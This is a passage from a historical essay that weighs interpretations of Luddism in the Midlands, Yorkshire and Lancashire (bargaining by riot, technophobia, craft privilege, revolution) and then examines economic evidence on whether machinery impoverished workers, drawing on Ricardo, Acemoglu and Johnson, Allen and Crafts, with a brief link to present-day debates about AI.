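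The attacks then died down, although attackers broke six more frames at Bulwell on April 13. Roberts thinks the peace was mainly due to the targeted hosiers coming to terms. The *Nottingham Journal* gave much of the credit to officers from Bow Street, the London police office. That explanation is weak because, as Binfield notes, the weeks of almost nightly attacks had passed without a single arrest. Luddite Bicentenary's *The Original Luddites* (2011), which reprints the *Journal*'s report, suggests that the authorities were too vain to admit that direct action had worked. Two London magistrates later attributed the calm to summer, when the poor were more comfortable and the nights were too short for mischief, and the season may well have helped.

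The attacks resumed in October. Early on the 22nd, men broke five stocking frames at the house of William Marshall, a knitter at Red Hill, near Arnold. The frames apparently belonged to James Pritt & Co., which Luddite Bicentenary (2011) connects with the Pritts who had promised in January not to cut prices. There is no direct evidence that the Pritts had broken their promise, though the attack might suggest it. The men also stole a large piece of cloth, which is harder to explain as bargaining.

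The hosiers gave way again in November. At a meeting in Nottingham, they moved the March prices closer to what the workmen wanted, and some makers of plain silk stockings agreed to pay sixpence more a pair for black ones. The knitters published an address thanking these employers and naming the firms that had signed. Randall takes this to mean that the Luddites would now leave those firms' frames alone. In Derbyshire, hosiers made concessions just over a week after the first attacks there, and Roberts thinks this largely confined the trouble to villages near the Nottinghamshire border.

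On December 4 the Nottingham hosiers offered to consider further proposals if the disorder ended, and violence fell for a time. It rose again once it became clear that many employers would ignore any agreement. A new agreement on December 28 was meant to raise average wages, but some hosiers refused to be bound by it. By the end of January, the *Nottingham Journal* was reporting nearly a hundred frames broken within a week.

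These agreements were weak because a hosier who ignored the agreed price could undersell those who paid it. The cotton weavers had hoped to solve the same problem with a legal minimum wage. Knitters could punish such a hosier by breaking frames, but only for as long as they kept it up.

### Which frames the Luddites broke

If the Luddites were bargaining, we would expect them to have attacked employers who refused their terms and left the others alone. The raid on Edward Hollingworth's house at Bulwell in November is the usual example, because Randall, following the *Nottingham Journal*, says the attackers smashed the wide frames and spared the standard ones.

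Hollingworth's own deposition makes the example less certain. Luddite Bicentenary's *10th November 1811* (2011), which draws on the deposition, reports that the attackers destroyed every frame in the house: five wide frames and two warp frames, another type of knitting machine. Hollingworth had already moved some frames to Nottingham. If this account is right, the house had no standard frames for the Luddites to spare.

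The raid was still selective in another way. Hollingworth was probably the "Mr H" of Bulwell who had received a letter from Ned Ludd telling him either to pull down his frames or to stop paying in goods and make his stockings in full fashion. If so, he could have complied without giving up knitting. Before the shooting started, the attackers again gave him a choice between letting them in and handing over the frames.

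Other attacks fit the same pattern. Luddite Bicentenary's *29th November 1811* (2011) reprints a *Leeds Mercury* report from late November that about two hundred men at Beeston had posted sentries and then broken the frames of "obnoxious Masters" (hated ones). In January the town clerk of Nottingham complained that the Luddites had shown "great Judgement and Discretion" in choosing victims whom the public already disliked. By then they were also breaking ordinary frames on which people worked at reduced prices, and some that women worked. Hatred of a particular machine does not easily explain these attacks.

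Contemporaries disagreed about what the targets had in common. The *Nottingham Review* said in December that the Luddites broke frames because of the poor goods made on them, and "not for being upon any new construction". The Duke of Newcastle, who was responsible for order in the county, blamed a newly invented machine that let manufacturers employ women in place of men, and the *Nottingham Journal* also thought the new construction mattered. The *Review* was right that wide frames were not new, and Randall points out that knitters had long used them for other goods without dispute. But the duke had noticed a real grievance about cheaper labor.

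### What machine-breaking achieved

Hobsbawm claimed only that wrecking was at least as effective as any other form of pressure available to groups like weavers and miners before national unions existed. He thought it fair to judge such workers by whether they kept their pay stable, because employers were always trying to reduce it. By that standard, the knitters succeeded in the spring of 1811 and, less completely, in the autumn, though neither success lasted a year. History Today's verdict that Luddism "spectacularly failed in its goals" is too sweeping for Nottinghamshire, although fair for the croppers.

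The longer-lasting results came from disputes about machines. In 1802 the shearmen of Wiltshire, who did the same work as the Yorkshire croppers, burned mills, barns and hayricks belonging to unpopular clothiers and destroyed loads of cloth. Hobsbawm was certain that this delayed the spread of machinery there. He cited an 1816 petition that said there had been "no giggs nor Frames at Trowbridge" during the war but that their number was now growing every day. That would be a delay of more than ten years, long enough to matter a good deal to a shearman who was forty in 1802.

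Farm laborers did better still. In the Swing riots, which peaked in 1830, they broke threshing machines across much of southern England in the name of an imaginary Captain Swing. They soon lost their wage gains, but the machines, as Hobsbawm put it, "did not return on anything like the old scale".

How much the rioters themselves achieved is uncertain, as he admitted. Some farmers had put their machines outside for the crowd to destroy, and many magistrates had advised farmers to stop using them. The radical journalist William Cobbett, quoted by Griffin, argued in 1831 that threshing machines were hardly profitable anyway, and that it was better to have men threshing by hand than doing useless work half-fed. If Cobbett was right about the profits, farmers lost little by leaving the machines unrepaired. A mill owner who could undersell his rivals with power looms had much more to lose.

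The looms did keep spreading. According to Horn, rioters in Lancashire attacked 21 factories and smashed 1,000 looms in 1826, many more than in 1812. In the Midlands, the Luddites broke a thousand frames in the main campaign, about one in twenty-five of those in use. That was enough to frighten particular hosiers, but far from enough to change how the trade worked.

Horn thinks the state made the difference. In 1789 French crowds destroyed hundreds of spinning machines in and around Rouen. Manufacturers could not rely on the government to protect them during the revolution, and many hesitated to install more machines. Saylor Academy's *Machine-Breaking in England and France* dates the resulting delay in mechanization to about 1800, and argues that in England, where the government used troops against the Luddites, machine-breaking "only accelerated" the trend it was meant to stop. The contrast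 with France is convincing, but the claim about acceleration is doubtful. The Luddites may have hardened the government's support for employers, but the Wiltshire evidence suggests that attacks could slow mechanization even in England.

### What it cost

The rioters killed far fewer people than the courts hanged. Horn, using the historian George Rudé's figures, reports that the Luddites and the Swing rioters together killed two people. The courts hanged more than thirty Luddites in 1812 and 1813, and nineteen people in 1830, nine of them for machine-breaking. These figures leave out men who died during the attacks, such as John Westby at Bulwell.

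The tactic also put knitters out of work, since families who rented a hosier's frames could lose their living when those frames were attacked. Other hosiers carted their frames to Nottingham for safety. Robert Baker, one of the two London magistrates, saw this happening in February 1812. In the letter published by The National Archives, he worried that it "must leave some of the country people without the means of work". The Luddites intercepted one such cart and smashed the frames by the roadside, which didn't help the people who had been renting them.

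Violence against employers also made lawful bargaining harder. In April 1812, while Henson's committee was seeking support for its bill, two men shot and wounded a Nottingham hosier named William Trentham. He was said to have cut the wages of two women and told them to complain to Ned Ludd. Randall thinks the shooting and the continuing disorder helped the bill's opponents. The Lords had other reasons for rejecting the bill, so the knitters might have lost anyway.

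### The villages

Roberts objects mainly that this line of interpretation makes the Luddites look too much like a trade union. Historians have paid most attention to the town of Nottingham, which had an organized committee, a petition and a campaign in Parliament. But only 16 of the 123 attacks he counts in the county took place in the town, none of them in the first wave. Most Luddites lived in villages such as Arnold, Basford and Bulwell, where he finds that neither union methods nor appeals to the law were central.

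The signatures on Henson's petition support him. In the town, 2,629 people signed, compared with 2,078 in the rest of Nottinghamshire, which had about three-quarters of the county's frames. The town therefore had nearly four times as many signatures per frame. A delegate from Basford complained that the men sent to London came from the lace and plain silk branches and were neglecting the coarser work that most villagers did. Much of the legal language in the Luddites' writings also seems to have come from lace workers, yet very few of the broken frames were lace frames.

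Village Luddism was also rougher than the word "bargaining" suggests. Some bands kept breaking frames during negotiations, broke them indiscriminately, robbed the owners, or spent the money they had collected on drink and new clothes. Almost a quarter of the incidents Roberts counts involved something other than frame-breaking, and half of these were arson. He connects this with a wider loss of ways to get by. After landowners enclosed the common land, villagers could no longer gather wood or graze animals there, and poor relief was meager.

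These findings count heavily against E. P. Thompson's suggestion, in his history of the English working class, that Henson's committee might have directed the frame-breakers. They weaken Hobsbawm's argument less, because he was explaining why people without a union would break machines. He had already said that unions "hardly as yet existed" in such trades and that this made little difference to his argument. Roberts largely agrees with him, since he thinks the villagers had few other ways to settle a dispute with a hosier, and he calls frame-breaking "a perfectly rational and highly effective response". As evidence of how the Luddites enforced solidarity, he cites James Towle's confession that they dug up the potato and onion beds of knitters who would not join them.

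Hobsbawm's account needs correcting on the question of control. He called wrecking "a technique of trade unionism", but a union can usually promise that its members will go back to work once the employer pays. Nobody could make that promise for every band in the Nottinghamshire villages, and no meeting of hosiers could answer for every employer. This is another reason the agreements of 1811 kept failing. Hosiers could raise the price of stockings, but they had no power to settle some of the villagers' other troubles, such as Basford's loss of its common land.

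## The case that the Luddites opposed machines, guarded privileges or sought revolution

The bargaining account fits the Nottinghamshire knitters best. A Yorkshire cropper had little to bargain over with a mill owner who had bought shearing frames, because the frames did the cropper's job. A wage dispute also doesn't easily explain why men in the North stole guns and swore secret oaths. Historians and polemicists have suggested instead that the Luddites hated machines, were defending a privileged place in the trade, or wanted revolution.

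### Hostility to machines

Binfield denies that the Luddites were "universally technophobes", but some may have been, most obviously the croppers. They attacked every shearing frame they could reach, and there is no evidence that an owner could have saved his by raising wages. In March 1812 someone writing in Ludd's name told a Yorkshire owner of shearing frames that the attacks would go on until Parliament put down "all Machinery hurtful to Commonality". The American writer Kirkpatrick Sale made the broadest case of this kind in *Rebels Against the Future* (1995), subtitled *The Luddites and Their War on the Industrial Revolution*. In Sale's view, the Luddites were resisting industrialism itself, and the machines were the part of it within their reach.

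Attacks on farm machinery would support Sale, because a cropper had no job to protect from a threshing machine. Navickas's *Luddism, Incendiarism, and the Defence of Rural 'Task-scapes' in 1812* describes fires in two Yorkshire barns that contained threshing machines, one at Carlton, near Barnsley, on April 17, and the other at Soothill, near Dewsbury, on May 10. A ten-year-old boy reported that a man on horseback asked him which local gentlemen owned threshing machines and then said, "I will have them all pulled down".

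The evidence is weaker than it looks. Nobody caught whoever started the fire at Soothill. The barn at Carlton belonged to a magistrate, and a Sheffield newspaper suggested that people who had rioted over potato prices in Barnsley had taken revenge on him. Matthew Tomlinson, who farmed near Wakefield, wrote in his diary that many of his neighbors had dismantled their threshing machines in panic. He ran his own for two days in late April or early May, and nobody touched it. Navickas thinks the farmers did more than the Luddites to spread the story that threshing machines would be attacked next.

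Workers' responses to the same machine in different places are better evidence of what they objected to. Scribbling engines carded wool, separating the fibers for spinning. Griffin notes that Yorkshire workers resisted the engines in the mid-1780s but then largely accepted them, because scribbling there was only one of several jobs that journeymen did in a clothier's workshop. In the West of England, specialist men made their whole living from scribbling, and they fought the engines hard from 1791. Resistance to spinning jennies also varied by region. Rioters around Blackburn and Bolton burned the first jennies in 1768 and 1769, but opposition faded as the growing cotton industry employed the people they displaced. In Somerset, riots in 1776 and 1781 kept jennies from wide use until the late 1780s.

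The historian Maxine Berg had complained that her colleagues studied riots against machines apart from the national debate about machinery. Griffin thinks Berg implied that the rioters had no ideas of their own, and that Randall (1986), in *The philosophy of Luddism*, successfully answered her. Randall studied the woolen workers of the West of England between about 1790 and 1809, before the Luddite movement began. In his work on this period, he stresses how long and bitterly they defended the customary rules of their trade. Workers who wanted to protect those rules could judge each machine by how it would affect them, and accept some machines while fighting others.

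The croppers were probably doing the same. By 1812 Yorkshire clothiers had used scribbling engines for a generation, so much of the cloth that croppers finished by hand must have contained wool carded by machine. The croppers did want to get rid of the shearing frame, which comes close to technophobia in the strict sense, but they opposed only that one machine. Even the phrase "hurtful to Commonality" implies that some machinery did no harm.

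Sale's broader reading has more support in disputes about land. Parliament passed an enclosure act for Horbury in 1809, and Josiah Foster, whose father owned the mill that Luddites wrecked there in 1812, received a substantial share of the enclosed land. The new owners closed or diverted footpaths. In July 1811 the authorities arrested four laborers for violently demolishing a wall and fence that blocked a road. Navickas argues that mill owners were taking away customary rights at work in much the same way that landowners were taking them away on the commons. She does not show that the people who pulled down the wall also attacked the mill. But if she is right about the connection, the Luddites around Horbury were resisting shearing frames and also much that had nothing to do with technology.

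### Women, colts and cheap stockings

A very different criticism is that the Luddites were protecting themselves from other workers. Gyges, in *Against the Luddites*, objects to treating them as forerunners of today's AI critics, and calls the movement a violent defense of "guild privilege, male supremacy, and craft hierarchy". Gyges cites the Cambridge historian Richard Jones, who found that the Luddites were "elite craftspeople" and never numbered more than a couple of thousand in an industry that employed a million. They had served seven-year apprenticeships and wanted the law to keep out anyone who had not. The new machines let lower-paid workers, including women, do the same jobs. Gyges thinks anyone who believes in equality should have welcomed that.

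"Elite" fairly describes the croppers but not the badly paid knitters in the coarse branches. The small number of active Luddites also does not prove that they acted only for themselves, since frame-breaking was dangerous work for small bands, and most of their neighbors would not inform on them.

The knitters' demand to exclude colts is harder to defend, because enforcing it would have taken work from people at least as poor as the Luddites. The knitters feared that colts would undercut them, but a minimum price for everyone's work would have prevented that without restricting who could work. Some of them also asked for fair prices, and could have made that their only demand.

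It is also difficult to tell whether the Luddites objected to women working the frames or to the women's wages, because hosiers hired women in order to pay less. The wide frame took less training than the ordinary one, and women and apprentices could work it, according to HiSCoD, a French database of historical social conflicts. In the winter of 1811 Nottinghamshire Luddites also broke some ordinary frames that women were working. But the men who shot the hosier William Trentham may have been siding with two women whose pay he had reportedly cut.

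If low pay was the only objection, though, the obvious remedy was to demand the same rate for women. This part of the criticism stands because the unions of the framework knitters and the twisthands, who worked lace machines, were reluctant to give women equal pay or status, according to the University of Nottingham's history of the local trades.

Gyges goes much further and accuses the Luddites of beating women in the streets. The cases behind this claim come from Glasgow, and none involved Luddites. Male cotton spinners there attacked women whom the firm of James Dunlop had hired to work small spinning machines, and killed one woman's mother. Engels appears to describe the same attacks in *Condition of the Working Class in England* (1845), and blames a spinners' union that had existed since 1816 and whose leaders were tried in 1838. Gyges also cites an 1810 resolution by weavers at Calton,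 near Glasgow, to take no new female apprentices except from their own families. These cases show that skilled men in several textile trades tried to keep women out, sometimes brutally, but they are not evidence of what Luddites did in Nottinghamshire or Yorkshire.

Machines often took work away from women, so it is also too simple to say that they opened the trade to women. When William Cobbett rode through the Avon valley in Wiltshire in 1826, he found that carding and spinning wool, once the usual employment of women and girls there, was "wholly gone" because the work had moved to machines in nearby towns. In *William Cobbett on the decline of the Old Woollen Towns, 1826* (2017), he blamed this for great misery in the valley and contrasted it with Worcester, where women still made gloves by hand at home and their families seemed to live better.

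The knitters gave little weight to the interests of people who bought cheap stockings, some of whom could not afford any other kind.

### Marx, Engels and Cobbett on machine-breaking

Gyges also quotes Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels, who are awkward authorities for left-wing admirers of the Luddites. The quotations are genuine, but not all of them concern the Luddites. In the harshest, Engels says that craft workers before the industrial revolution "were merely toiling machines" in the service of a few aristocrats. He was writing about country weavers before the spinning jenny, which he dates to 1764, and he imagined them as contented people who "never talked politics, never conspired, never thought". That description does not fit the Luddites, who did conspire.

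Engels was more respectful of the workers who broke machines. He wrote that workers had at first protested only through individual crime, and first opposed the bourgeoisie "as a class" when they resisted machinery. But he thought machine-breaking was ineffective because it was local and attacked only one feature of the social order, and employers brought in the machines anyway once the authorities had punished the culprits.

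Marx and Engels came closest to Gyges's view in *The Communist Manifesto* (1848). They wrote that workers at an early stage attack the tools of production and use force to try to regain the "vanished status" of the medieval craftsman. The passage is about the young working class in general and does not name the Luddites. The knitters' appeals to an old charter and a Tudor apprenticeship law fit the description quite well, but their stocking frame does not, since no medieval craftsman used one.

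Marx named the Luddites in the first volume of *Capital* (1867). He attributed their movement "chiefly" to the power loom, which was wrong for both the Midlands and Yorkshire. He then said that workers needed "both time and experience" to distinguish machinery from the use capitalists made of it. He separated such revolts from the wage disputes of earlier manufacture, which he said were "in no sense directed against its existence". The knitters' actions resembled those wage disputes. His criticism applies better to the Lancashire crowds that burned looms.

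Pièces et main d'œuvre, a French group opposed to industrial technology, has turned the criticism around. In its preface to *Une armée de justiciers*, a translation of E. P. Thompson's chapter on the Luddites, the group argues that the Luddites saw through Marx's distinction thirty years before he drew it. On this view, a machine cannot be neatly separated from the relations between the people who own it and the people who work it.

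Marx himself supplied some evidence for that. A few pages after the passage on the Luddites, he called machinery "the most powerful weapon for repressing strikes". He quoted the engineer James Nasmyth, who introduced self-acting tools because of the engineers' strikes of 1851 and cut the number of men he employed from 1,500 to 750. Workers have a reason to attack a machine if their employer bought it partly to defeat them, and they can see that reason without being confused about capitalism.

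In his *Letter to the Luddites* of 1816, Cobbett declared that there could be no "solid opposition" to machinery. According to Griffin's summary, he reasoned that employers would use the wages they saved to hire labor elsewhere, so total output would rise. This carried weight because Cobbett was a leading radical and no friend of the manufacturers. Ten years later, in the Avon valley, he still thought the principles correct, but said that he had argued in the abstract and that "their application cannot be universal". He now wrote that a labor-saving machine is desirable if the community has it at home and keeps the profit, but harmful if strangers own it elsewhere and local people must support the neighbors it has put out of work.

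### Oaths, guns and proclamations

The view that the Luddites sought revolution owes most to Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963). He set out to rescue "the Luddite cropper", among others, from "the enormous condescension of posterity". He conceded that the insurrectionary plots of these years "may have been foolhardy", but he took them seriously. He thought the oaths and the delegates who traveled between regions suggested a connected and possibly revolutionary movement. The anarchist essay *Who Killed Ned Ludd?*, published by Fifth Estate, goes further and describes Luddism as a widespread revolutionary movement.

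The best evidence that the Luddites sought revolution comes from Yorkshire. In the leaflet of early 1812, General Ludd called for arms and said that "all Nobles and Tyrants must be brought down". Binfield also quotes its call to "crush the old Government & establish a new one". After the defeat at Rawfolds, the Yorkshire Luddites mostly stopped attacking machines and began collecting weapons. Men drilled at the edge of Soothill wood on June 6, and magistrates heard that they were preparing for a secret meeting on Tingley Moor five days later. As late as September, a patrol at Soothill found a group of armed men who refused to disperse. There are also hints of contact between regions. A spy working for a Huddersfield magistrate seized a letter to a "General Ludd, junior" at Huddersfield from "Peter Plush", who called himself secretary to General Ludd senior at Nottingham.

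Malcolm Thomis was not persuaded, and argued in *The Luddites* (1970) that Luddism was local, had no central leader or committee, and was best suited to isolated villages. He did not deny that men swore oaths or that delegates traveled, but he thought both were marginal. He wrote that Luddites in different districts may have felt some kinship, but that nobody could show they had joined forces. He saw much of the later violence, including some arms thefts, as part of a general rise in crime that the disturbances had set off. Thomis relied heavily on skeptical observers such as General Maitland, who commanded troops in the North.

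The disagreement is largely about which witnesses to trust. Roberts (2021), in *E.P. Thompson, Shirley, and the Antinomian Tradition in West Riding Luddism*, points out that Thompson drew heavily on Frank Peel, a Yorkshire journalist who published his history in 1880. Peel had collected local memories, and Roberts calls the result "part myth, part testament of survivors". Peel wrote that people still talked of "a general rising" in June 1812 and that raids for arms took place almost every night.

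Official evidence has the opposite weakness, because the government paid people to find conspiracies. The Victorian Web reproduces a statement made in Parliament in 1812 that ten of the people at a meeting on Deanmoor, near Manchester, were spies sent by magistrates. The speaker called them "the very ringleaders of the mischief" and said they had incited acts that the others would not have thought of. Some of what magistrates took for revolution was evidently the work of their own spies. A secret organization would have left few reliable records, so the lack of membership lists is only weak evidence against Thompson. But that lack doesn't support his case either, and the rising that people talked about never happened.

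Thompson also thought that some Yorkshire Luddites were Antinomians, heirs of a radical Protestant tradition whose followers held that God's elect did not have to obey the moral law. Charlotte Brontë had portrayed them similarly in her novel *Shirley* (1849). Roberts finds little explicit evidence for this, but he thinks the tradition survived in working-class culture and helped people justify defying the authorities. That would make the language of the proclamations less surprising in a district full of Methodists and dissenters.

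Navickas rejects the idea that Luddism was a stage on the way to democracy or class politics, but she also doubts that it was a series of isolated outbursts. She interprets the drilling as a way for people to temporarily reclaim moors and roads that landowners were closing off, using habits learned from poaching and other quiet forms of defiance. Elsewhere, according to Griffin, she has described the general's title and the mock-military manner as a "cathartic reaction" to the pressures of nearly twenty years of war. She argues that much of the fear of rebellion came from property owners, who grouped begging, theft, arson and drilling together as Luddism.

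This explains why northern Luddism took the form it did, and why the authorities were so alarmed. It explains the guns and the Yorkshire leaflet less well. People do not need muskets to reclaim a footpath, and whoever wrote the leaflet wanted a new government. Most likely, a small but unknown number of men hoped for a rising, while many more shared their anger and enjoyed frightening the magistrates.

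### The three regions

In the Midlands, the charge of guarding privileges explains why knitters objected to particular workers as well as to low prices, which the bargaining account does not. The claims that the Luddites opposed machines or sought revolution explain little there. The knitters themselves worked on stocking frames, and Binfield considers them the least insurrectionary of the Luddites. That began to change by mid-1812, when negotiation and frame-breaking had both failed to win lasting terms. In June someone in Nottingham sent a letter threatening the Prince Regent.

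Each reading has some truth in Yorkshire, partly because each describes the same few thousand croppers at a different moment. They were a skilled elite protected by old laws. When Parliament repealed those laws, they attacked the machines that the laws had failed to stop, and when the large mills proved too strong, some turned to weapons and talk of a new government. By this account, the revolutionary language was more a result of defeat than an original aim. But the leaflet appeared before Rawfolds, so at least one writer had revolutionary aims before that defeat.

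No single explanation fits the unrest in Lancashire and Cheshire. On April 13, 1812, Stockport spinners joined carters and colliers from nearby villages in a food riot at Macclesfield. The next day, by Griffin's account, the same group broke the windows of a steam-powered factory at Edgley, and later returned, forced their way in and broke the looms. At Bolton a week later, a food riot in the market was followed by fires in a bleacher's haystack and on newly enclosed moorland. The looms were a real target, since weavers had good reason to fear them, but colliers did not weave for a living and had reason to protest about food.

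## Whether machines made workers poorer, in the 1800s and with AI

The weavers who broke power looms in 1812 feared that the machines would make them poorer. The judge who sentenced the Yorkshire Luddites called such fears a delusion, and many economists have since agreed with him, at least about the long run. They use the term "Luddite fallacy" for the belief that labor-saving machines cause lasting unemployment.

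### The optimists' case

On this view, it is a mistake to assume that the amount of work is fixed. A machine lets fewer people make the same quantity of goods, so costs fall and competition forces prices down. Customers then buy more of the goods or spend the savings on something else, and both kinds of spending create work.

The economist David Ricardo, in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, explained why he had long believed this. If new machinery let the same workers make four times as many stockings, but people wanted only twice as many, half of the workers would have to leave the trade. But the owner of the money that used to pay them would still want to earn a profit on it, so he would hire them to make something else. Ricardo thought there would always be something else to make, because he agreed with Adam Smith that a person can eat only so much, but that the desire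 for clothes, furniture and other comforts has no clear limit.

Cotton spinning seemed to show that machines did not make workers poorer. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) report in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s and about 300 hours by around 1795. The cheap yarn still had to be woven, so the number of handloom weavers rose from 108,000 in 1788 to 184,000 in 1806, and many former spinners took up weaving. The historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond thought this example led economists to expect every later machine to be equally painless.

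The optimists' claim is about the whole economy, and the Luddites did not need to deny it. A cropper could believe that there would be new work in the country as a whole and still expect the shearing frame to ruin him.

### Ricardo changes his mind

In 1819 Ricardo told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labor. Two years later he added a chapter to the third edition of his book saying he had been wrong. The chapter gives the example of a capitalist with £20,000, who has £7,000 in buildings and tools and spends £13,000 on wages. His workers produce £15,000 worth of food and other necessities a year, which replaces the wages and leaves him a profit of £2,000. One year he has half of them build a machine instead.

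| | Ordinary year | Building year | Following year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages paid | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Necessities produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Machine produced | none | £7,500 | none |
| Profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |

At the end of the year spent building the machine, the capitalist is as rich as before, but £7,500 of his wealth is now the machine. After he takes his profit, he has only £5,500 left for wages, a fall of 58%. The following year's output covers those wages and the same profit, so he has no reason to regret the change. Ricardo concluded that owners' income can hold steady or rise while the fund that supports workers shrinks, and that the workers' opinion that machinery often harmed them was therefore "not founded on prejudice and error".

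In his second case, a farmer finds that he would earn more by feeding horses the food that supports fifty laborers. Total output can then rise while the laborers lose, unless the farm's income grows enough to employ both them and the horses.

Ricardo did not want to discourage machinery. He had imagined a sudden invention to make the principle clear, but he thought that in practice machines arrived gradually and that owners mostly bought them with new savings, not with money already used to pay workers. He also expected cheaper goods to make saving easier, and the extra capital to employ the displaced workers in time. He warned that if Britain rejected machines, its capital would move abroad, where it would employ no British workers.

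Later optimists treated Ricardo's argument as an exception. Nassau Senior, who defended machinery, accepted in *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830) that it could lower the general rate of wages in two cases. One was Ricardo's, where workers build machines instead of producing goods for workers to consume. The other was a machine that uses up more of those goods than it produces, as the farmer's horses might. The dispute became about how often such harm happened.

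It is not certain what changed Ricardo's mind. Acemoglu and Johnson think it was probably the distress of the handloom weavers, which he would have heard about while serving on Parliament's committee on the Poor Laws. They point out that in 1817 he had rejected a very similar argument from another economist, John Barton, which suggests that he changed his mind more because of events than because of the argument's logic.

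### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

Ricardo assumed that employers pay wages out of a stock of food and other necessities, an idea that economists later abandoned. Acemoglu and Johnson instead treat production as a set of tasks, each done by people or machines. Automation moves some tasks from people to machines, which reduces the demand for labor (the displacement effect). It also makes production cheaper, and as the economy grows, employers need more people for the tasks people still do (the productivity effect). New technology may also create new tasks, such as maintaining locomotives, which raise the demand for labor if people do them.

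The result depends on the size of each effect. Suppose 100 workers and some machines produce $1,000 worth of goods a week, and workers as a group receive a share of output equal to the share of tasks they do. (Real wages do not follow such a simple rule.) Machines then take over a quarter of the workers' tasks.

| | Before | Automation alone | Automation and new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly output | $1,000 | $1,200 | $1,300 |
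| Workers' share of tasks | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| Total wages | $800 | $720 | $910 |
| Wage per worker | $8.00 | $7.20 | $9.10 |
| Income of the machines' owners | $200 | $480 | $390 |

In the middle column, output rises by 20% and wages fall by 10%. Without new tasks, output would have to grow by more than a third, to over $1,333, before workers were better off. In the last column, new tasks give workers back half of what they lost, and their pay rises by about 14%. A machine that is only slightly cheaper than the people it replaces is the worst for workers, because it takes over their tasks but adds little to output.

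Bargaining power also matters, because employers may keep most of the gain even when workers become more valuable to them. In the early nineteenth century fewer than one British man in ten could vote, and the Combination Acts prohibited unions. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that new tasks became widespread only after about 1850, and that wages then rose with productivity partly because more men could vote and unions could negotiate. In their view, employers choose what kind of technology to develop, and laws and bargaining can influence that choice.

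### The handloom weavers

Cotton handloom weavers are the best-documented victims of a machine in this period, though they had first benefited from spinning machines. Robert Allen (2016), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, estimated what a good weaver could earn by taking the price of a standard piece of cloth, subtracting the cost of the yarn and the manufacturer's other costs and income, and multiplying by the number of pieces a man could weave in a week. His estimates agree fairly well with contemporary reports of earnings. In the early 1790s weavers earned about as much as building laborers. For roughly twenty years from the late 1790s they usually earned more, because factories were spinning more yarn than the existing weavers could weave.

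Allen argues that this prosperity helped destroy the trade. The first commercial power loom, which William Horrocks patented in 1803, wove at barely half the speed of a good handloom weaver. It could still compete because mills ran it for 12 to 14 hours a day and hired women to tend it for less than a handloom weaver earned. If weavers had earned less, such a poor machine would not have been worth using, and inventors would have had to spend much more to develop a better one.

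Handloom weavers' pay fell severely. In the wage series that Acemoglu and Johnson use, their average weekly earnings fell from 20 shillings in 1806 to 8s 3d in 1820, while cotton factory workers earned about 10 shillings throughout. A parliamentary committee of 1835 calculated how much flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat a weaver's weekly income would buy. The average of the four fell from 281 lb in 1797–1804 to 103 lb in 1818–1825. The committee was responding to weavers' petitions, and its witnesses had a reason to exaggerate, but people with no sympathy for the weavers described the same decline.

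It is less clear that the power loom caused the early part of the fall. Britain had only about 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820, when it had 240,000 handloom weavers. On Allen's figures for speed and working hours, the looms of 1820 could have done the work of about 25,000 weavers, roughly a tenth of the total, though other historians put the machine's advantage higher by the mid-1820s. Weaving was also easy to learn, and the number of weavers grew by almost a third between 1806 and 1820, so more people were competing for the work. The end of the war in 1815 made this worse because, as Ricardo noted, peace lowers wages by sending soldiers and sailors to look for other jobs. The power loom's main effect probably came later, as the number in use rose to at least 100,000 by 1833.

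Even so, few weavers left the trade, and between 200,000 and 250,000 remained in the early 1830s. Some did not want to give up their independence for a factory's hours and discipline. Many had no other work to go to, because spinning was already mechanized, the mills employed only 11,000 people in weaving in 1820, and no other industry nearby was growing fast enough to take them.

### Engels' pause

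Wages in one trade can collapse while workers in general prosper. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) examines whether British workers in general did prosper, by comparing estimates of output per worker with estimates of real wages, meaning earnings adjusted for the cost of living. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% but real wages rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Allen named the first period after Friedrich Engels, who described its poverty in 1845, just as it was ending.

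Allen estimates that profits rose from about 20% of national income in the late eighteenth century to over 40% by the middle of the nineteenth, while labor's share fell from about 60% to around half. He argues that the new technology needed a great deal of capital, which was scarce and so earned high profits. Owners invested much of those profits, and once the country had built up enough capital, wages began to rise with output. Acemoglu and Johnson, who give more weight to new tasks and political power, are less inclined to see the delay in wage growth as a necessary stage. Other historians blame the delay on bad harvests, the wars with France and the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive until 1846.

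Some economists doubt that there was much of a pause. Gregory Clark thinks that wages grew faster and output more slowly than Allen does, so workers gained the most from industrialization. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, keeps Allen's wage series, which he thinks is more reliable than the optimistic ones, but combines it with newer estimates of output. Between 1770 and 1820, output per worker rose by about 16% and real wages by about 12%. This small gap widened in the 1820s and 1830s, then narrowed.

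Crafts also finds that labor's share of national income did not fall in the first half of the nineteenth century, with estimates of about 56% in 1800 and 60% in 1860. His answer differs from Allen's because he adjusts wages by the prices of what Britain produced rather than what workers bought. Cotton cloth and other exports were becoming much cheaper, while workers spent most of their money on food and rent. Workers could therefore receive a steady share of the value of what the country made even if their wages bought little more than before. In Crafts's figures, the share going to profits grew at the expense of landowners.

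He adds that the population grew by more than 1% a year between 1770 and 1820. He calculates that such fast growth would have cut real wages by about a quarter in earlier centuries. Even a small rise in wages was therefore good by past standards, and without the new industries workers might have become much poorer.

Crafts's criticism is convincing on labor's share, so Engels' pause is a weaker precedent than it first appears for the claim that machines shift income from workers to owners. It is still a good precedent for slow wage growth. Average real wages rose little, if at all, until well into the 1810s on Clark's figures, and did not rise much until the 1830s on Allen's.

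### The weaver and his grandchildren

The people who lost and the people who gained were mostly different people, which these averages don't show. A weaver who was 25 in 1806 saw his pay fall by more than half before he was 40. He was 59 in 1840, when wages in general began to keep up with output. A grandchild who started work in 1860 could expect real wages to keep rising until the end of the century, and could buy cotton cloth for far less than it cost in 1800. The optimists were right about the grandchild, but the market gave the weaver no share of those later gains.

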